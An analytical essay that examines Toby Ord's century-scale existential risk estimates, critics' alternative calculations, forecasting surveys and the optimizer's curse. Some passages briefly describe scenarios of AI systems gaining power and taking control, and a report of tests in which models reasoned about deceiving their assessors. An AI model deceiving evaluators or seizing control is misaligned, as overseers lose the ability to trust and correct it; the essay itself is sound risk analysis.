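*Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries. If natural dangers had carried a 1 percent chance of extinction per century, the chance of lasting this long would be 0.99 to the power of 2,000, or about two in a billion. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) concluded that the natural risk is probably below one in 87,000 per year. At that rate, humanity would have had about a 10 percent chance of surviving for 200,000 years. The record of the genus *Homo* is about ten times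 longer and lowers the limit to one in 870,000 per year, or roughly one in 8,700 per century. Ord's estimate of the natural risk is one in 10,000 per century.

This argument even covers natural dangers that nobody has discovered, because humanity survived those as well. But it gives an upper limit on the risk rather than an estimate, and that limit is tighter for extinction than for the permanent collapse of civilization, because civilization is far younger than the species.

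Ord's estimate of one in 1,000 for climate change has a different basis, as it mostly reflects his doubt about climate models. He told Wiblin and colleagues that he had expected to show fairly clearly that climate change poses little existential risk, but found this harder than he thought. He wanted at least to rule out a runaway greenhouse effect, in which the oceans evaporate and all complex life dies. A paper in *Nature* found that no amount of carbon dioxide could cause one, but Ord thinks a single paper can justify only so much confidence. He also learned of a "moist greenhouse" effect that might add 40°C of warming. It probably can't happen either, but scientists are less sure, and some models suggest that it might.

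Ord estimates the risk from engineered pandemics at more than 300 times the risk from natural ones, mainly because people could create a pandemic intentionally. Natural selection favours pathogens that spread, and favours killing the host only when that helps them spread, but a weapons program or a cult could aim directly at mass death. He attributes little of the risk to laboratory research that makes existing diseases somewhat worse. These reasons support a large gap between the two estimates, but they don't show why the risk from engineered pandemics should be one in 30 rather than one in 300.

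Ord gives even less support for his estimate of unforeseen risks. He observes that people discovered many of the known threats in the last hundred years, and he sees no particular sign that such discoveries are running out.

He did break the AI row into parts. He put the chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century at about 50 percent. If they do, he thinks humanity has an 80 percent chance of staying in charge of its future, which leaves a 20 percent chance of losing control:

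0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1

For the first number, Ord could draw on surveys of AI researchers. In one that he cites, researchers gave a 50 percent chance that AI would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. But those who were asked about occupations instead of tasks gave a 50 percent chance by 2138. The second number relies more on the argument that humans control the planet because of their mental abilities, so they could lose that control to something with greater ones.

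Data on past harm can't replace that argument. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal points out that a trend drawn from deaths caused by AI so far would probably imply a very low risk of extinction. But that trend would describe current systems, and people are worried about future ones.

### Objections to Ord's method

Ord accepts that his numbers are subjective, but he told Wiblin and colleagues that it would have been almost irresponsible to write a whole book about these risks and describe them only in words.

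Michael Aird objected that a margin of a factor of 3 implies too much precision. A commenter on *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* replied that the margin describes how far Ord thinks new information could change his estimates, so it doesn't require a known true value. This is a fair reading, but the margin still looks too narrow for AI. Halving both of the numbers behind the AI estimate would lower it to 2.5 percent, which is outside the range.

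The four critics of Chapter 6 objected that Ord had no documented procedure and no record as a forecaster. They cited Philip Tetlock's finding that experts often predict political and economic events less well than simple rules do. The best reply is in their own essay, where they write that there is no evidence that forecasting is useful more than about five years ahead. If so, a good record on short-term questions would not have shown that Ord's estimates for a century were right. A written procedure would still have helped, because readers could then dispute the steps. The critics disagreed among themselves about whether unreliable numbers are better than none.

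Data scientist Steven Stern (2023), in *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction this century?*, distinguishes the calibration of a set of probabilities from its discrimination. Probabilities are well calibrated if events happen at the stated rates, so that it rains on one in six of the days given a one-in-six chance of rain. They discriminate well if more likely events rank above less likely ones. Stern thinks Ord's ranking may be useful but that nobody can check the calibration, because extinction can happen only once.

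Ord could answer that he needs more than a ranking. The same ranking would fit a total of one in six or one in 6,000, and only the first supports his claim that humanity can't survive many centuries like this one. The ranking is also no easier to check than the values, and Stern would rank AI much lower.

Even the asteroid estimate is open to dispute. Stern cites a 2022 calculation by Jean-Marc Salotti that puts the chance of an extinction-level impact in the next century at about one in 300 million, while Ord puts it at one in a million. Ord's figure also includes comets, but the gap is still far wider than a factor of 3.

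### Fodor's lower estimates

James Fodor argued that Ord's two largest named risks are much too high, and he showed his working. For an engineered pandemic to cause extinction, he listed five conditions:

- A pathogen capable of causing extinction must be possible (1 percent).
- People must become able to make it this century (10 percent).
- Someone must produce and release it (20 percent).
- Public health measures must fail in all major countries (10 percent).
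- Medicine must fail to produce an answer in time (10 percent).

Each probability assumes that the earlier conditions hold. Their product is two in a million, about 17,000 times lower than Ord's figure. Fodor considers the first condition so unlikely because even a disease that killed 90 percent of people, as the deadliest strain of Ebola can, would leave hundreds of millions alive. If about 7,000 people are enough to continue the species, a pathogen would have to kill more than 99.9999 percent of humanity, directly or indirectly.

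For AI, he agreed with Ord's 50 percent chance that the technology will be developed. He then gave a 10 percent chance to each of three further steps: the system gains the power to take over, has a reason to do so, and keeps control permanently or causes extinction. Multiplying these gives a risk of one in 2,000, which is 200 times lower than Ord's estimate.

Fodor says nobody should take his exact numbers very seriously. His pandemic calculation covers only extinction, while Ord's estimate also includes the permanent collapse of civilization. A more general problem is that multiplying many small probabilities gives a tiny result, which depends on how the author divides the scenario into steps.

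The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah showed this in a reply. Using Fodor's steps for AI, he got about 1 percent, largely because he doubted that any single system could take over. He then allowed for many AI systems taking power together, which he thought more plausible, and got 8 percent, close to Ord's figure.

Replacing Ord's figures in both rows with Fodor's still leaves a total of 5.6 percent, or about one in 18, assuming the risks are independent. Nearly all of that comes from the rows for unforeseen and other anthropogenic risks, which Fodor did not examine.

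### Judging the parts and judging the whole

A bias in judgment could affect how Ord's separate estimates relate to his total. In 1994 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler published support theory, which predicts that people give a whole category a lower probability than the sum of the probabilities they give its parts. Naming the parts brings to mind cases that people overlook when they consider only the broad category. In one experiment, students put the chance that a random death in the United States had a natural cause at 58 percent. When students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their answers added up to 73 percent.

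Ord's separate estimates add up to 19.0 percent, more than his total of 16.7 percent, as support theory predicts. But ordinary rounding and overlap between the risks would also produce a gap of this size. The bias could have inflated both the separate estimates and the total if Ord judged the threats one by one and then combined them, but it would not have affected the total if he judged that first and divided it up. Nobody can tell whether the bias applies without knowing which he judged first. It is also unclear whether judging the parts or the whole is more accurate, since people who consider only the whole may forget some of its parts.

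### Estimates from other groups

Two surveys can be compared with Ord's estimates. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom informally polled participants at an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests). Participants in both surveys estimated the risk of extinction by 2100, and the table gives their median answers.

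| Threat | Ord, existential catastrophe by 2120 | 2008 conference, extinction by 2100 | 2022 domain experts, extinction by 2100 | 2022 superforecasters, extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 5% | 3% | 0.38% |
| Engineered pandemics | 3.3% | 2% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 1% | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Total | 16.7% | 19% | 6% | 1% |

The surveys asked about extinction, which is narrower than existential catastrophe, and Ord's estimates cover 20 more years. Someone who agreed with him completely would therefore have given the surveys lower numbers than his, so part of the gap between Ord and the 2022 groups comes from the different questions. The 2008 median is higher than Ord's total even though it covers a narrower event. Ord's estimate for nuclear war is well below those of both the conference participants and the experts.

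The wording of a question can affect the answer more than who is asked. When the institute asked members of the public for the percentage chance of extinction by 2100, the median answer was 5 percent. Another group saw examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and then answered in odds. Their median was one in 15 million. Ord's table uses odds and goes down to one in a billion, so he had at least considered very small probabilities.

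In 2025 the institute checked the tournament forecasts whose dates had passed. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given 8.6 percent. AI systems reached it that July. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, which is a reason to trust their low estimates of AI risk somewhat less. But forecasters' accuracy on the short-term questions did not correlate with their estimates of the long-term risk.

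### The optimizer's curse

In *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* (June 2026), titotal made a more radical criticism based on a statistical effect called the optimizer's curse. When someone estimates many quantities with some error and ranks them, the items at the top tend to be those with the largest overestimates. Suppose threat A has a true probability of 0.25 percent and threat B has one of 1 percent. If an evaluator overestimates A by a factor of 8 and gets B about right, A ranks first at 2 percent.

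To measure the effect, titotal simulated an evaluator who ranks 100 threats. The true probabilities follow a power law with a minimum of one in ten million, so threats of one in 1,000 are much rarer than threats of one in a million. Each of the evaluator's estimates is the true probability multiplied by a random error, which is within a factor of 100 in either direction about 68 percent of the time. Over thousands of runs, the evaluator overestimated the top-ranked threat by a median factor of about 60,000. In one run, the evaluator put the top threat at 6.64 percent when its true probability was 0.00002 percent.

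The curse also exaggerates speculative threats more than well-understood ones. When half of the threats were speculative, with the usual error, and half were well understood, with a smaller error, the top speculative threat typically looked 175 times as dangerous as the top well-understood one but was actually a quarter as dangerous. Ord's estimate for AI is 100 times his estimate for nuclear war.

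A commenter, dan.pandori, replied that the parameters explain the whole result, because the simulated dangers vary too little and the errors are too large. titotal then reran the model with more varied dangers and smaller errors. The median overestimate fell from tens of thousands to over 100, which is still a serious error.

Another commenter, Jack_S, objected that the model practically rules out high-probability threats from the start and leaves no room for learning from evidence. With the original settings, the chance that a list of 100 threats contains even one with a true probability of 10 percent or more is indeed low, about one in 10,000. An evaluator who reported such a threat would almost certainly be wrong, however good their reasons. Jack_S added that several people had independently identified AI as a danger, often long before anyone ranked it.

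The form of the error matters as much as the ranking. An error that is equally likely to multiply or divide an estimate by 100 raises the average, because a few enormous overestimates outweigh all the underestimates. With titotal's settings, and ignoring the cap at 100 percent, the average multiplier is about 40,000 before any ranking.

The essay therefore gives a good reason to lower Ord's estimate for AI somewhat, because AI came first on a list of very uncertain estimates, but it doesn't give much guidance on the size of the reduction. Debate may not correct such errors, since titotal notes that few participants in the 2022 tournament changed their minds, even though the organizers paid for persuasive arguments.

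### How the total responds to the rows

These disputes matter far more to the total than correlation does. The following figures assume independence:

| Change to Ord's rows | Total risk |
|---|---|
| No change | 17.8% |
| Every row a third as large | 6% |
| Every row three times as large | 47% |
| AI alone a third as large | 12% |
| AI alone three times as large | 36% |

The second and third lines use only Ord's own margin of error, and give totals ranging from about one in 16 to almost one in two. These are extreme cases because they require every estimate to be wrong in the same direction. That could happen if Ord is generally too gloomy or too hopeful about how people respond to danger. Changing the AI row alone can double the total or cut it by a third.

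### What Ord has said since 2020

In his 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord gave no new numbers. He said he had rounded the old ones, usually to the nearest factor of 10, and that none had "moved that far".

Ord thought the risk from climate change had gone down. The world was no longer heading for the highest emissions, and scientists had narrowed the range of warming they considered likely if carbon dioxide doubled, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, which made extreme outcomes less probable. In a later discussion of the talk, he wrote that "mixed" might be a better summary, given the unusually hot period that followed. He thought nuclear risk had gone up after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, with the last arms treaty between Russia and the United States due to expire and a major funder leaving the field. He saw changes in both directions for pandemic risk, including much faster vaccine development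 and AI systems that might help attackers.

He also called the picture for AI mixed. The book had focused on agents (systems that pursue goals in the world), and the leading systems of 2020 learned by playing games. Language models were not agents in themselves. They had learned a great deal about human values from human writing, and he thought their reliance on it might cause them to level off near human ability. But the largest technology companies had begun to race each other, though governments had started to take the danger seriously.

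By November 2025, some of the reassuring points had weakened. In the interview *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025), Ord said that developers had returned to training by trial and reward, which was pushing models past the human level in programming and mathematics and making them more like agents again. He described tests in which models reasoned about how to deceive the people assessing them. In the book he had called the case for AI risk the most speculative of those for the major risks, but he now said it was "certainly less speculative". He thought AI posed the most risk of any threat, at least for this decade, but again gave no new probability. He also said that progress might stall, or that aligning AI might not be so hard.

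His one in ten for AI is therefore a judgment from 2020, and one of the two numbers behind it is now more out of date than the other. A reader who now thinks people will almost certainly create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and who keeps Ord's 20 percent for losing control, should double the AI estimate to 20 percent. That raises the total to 27 percent. To keep the AI estimate at one in ten, the reader would have to halve Ord's chance of losing control to 10 percent.
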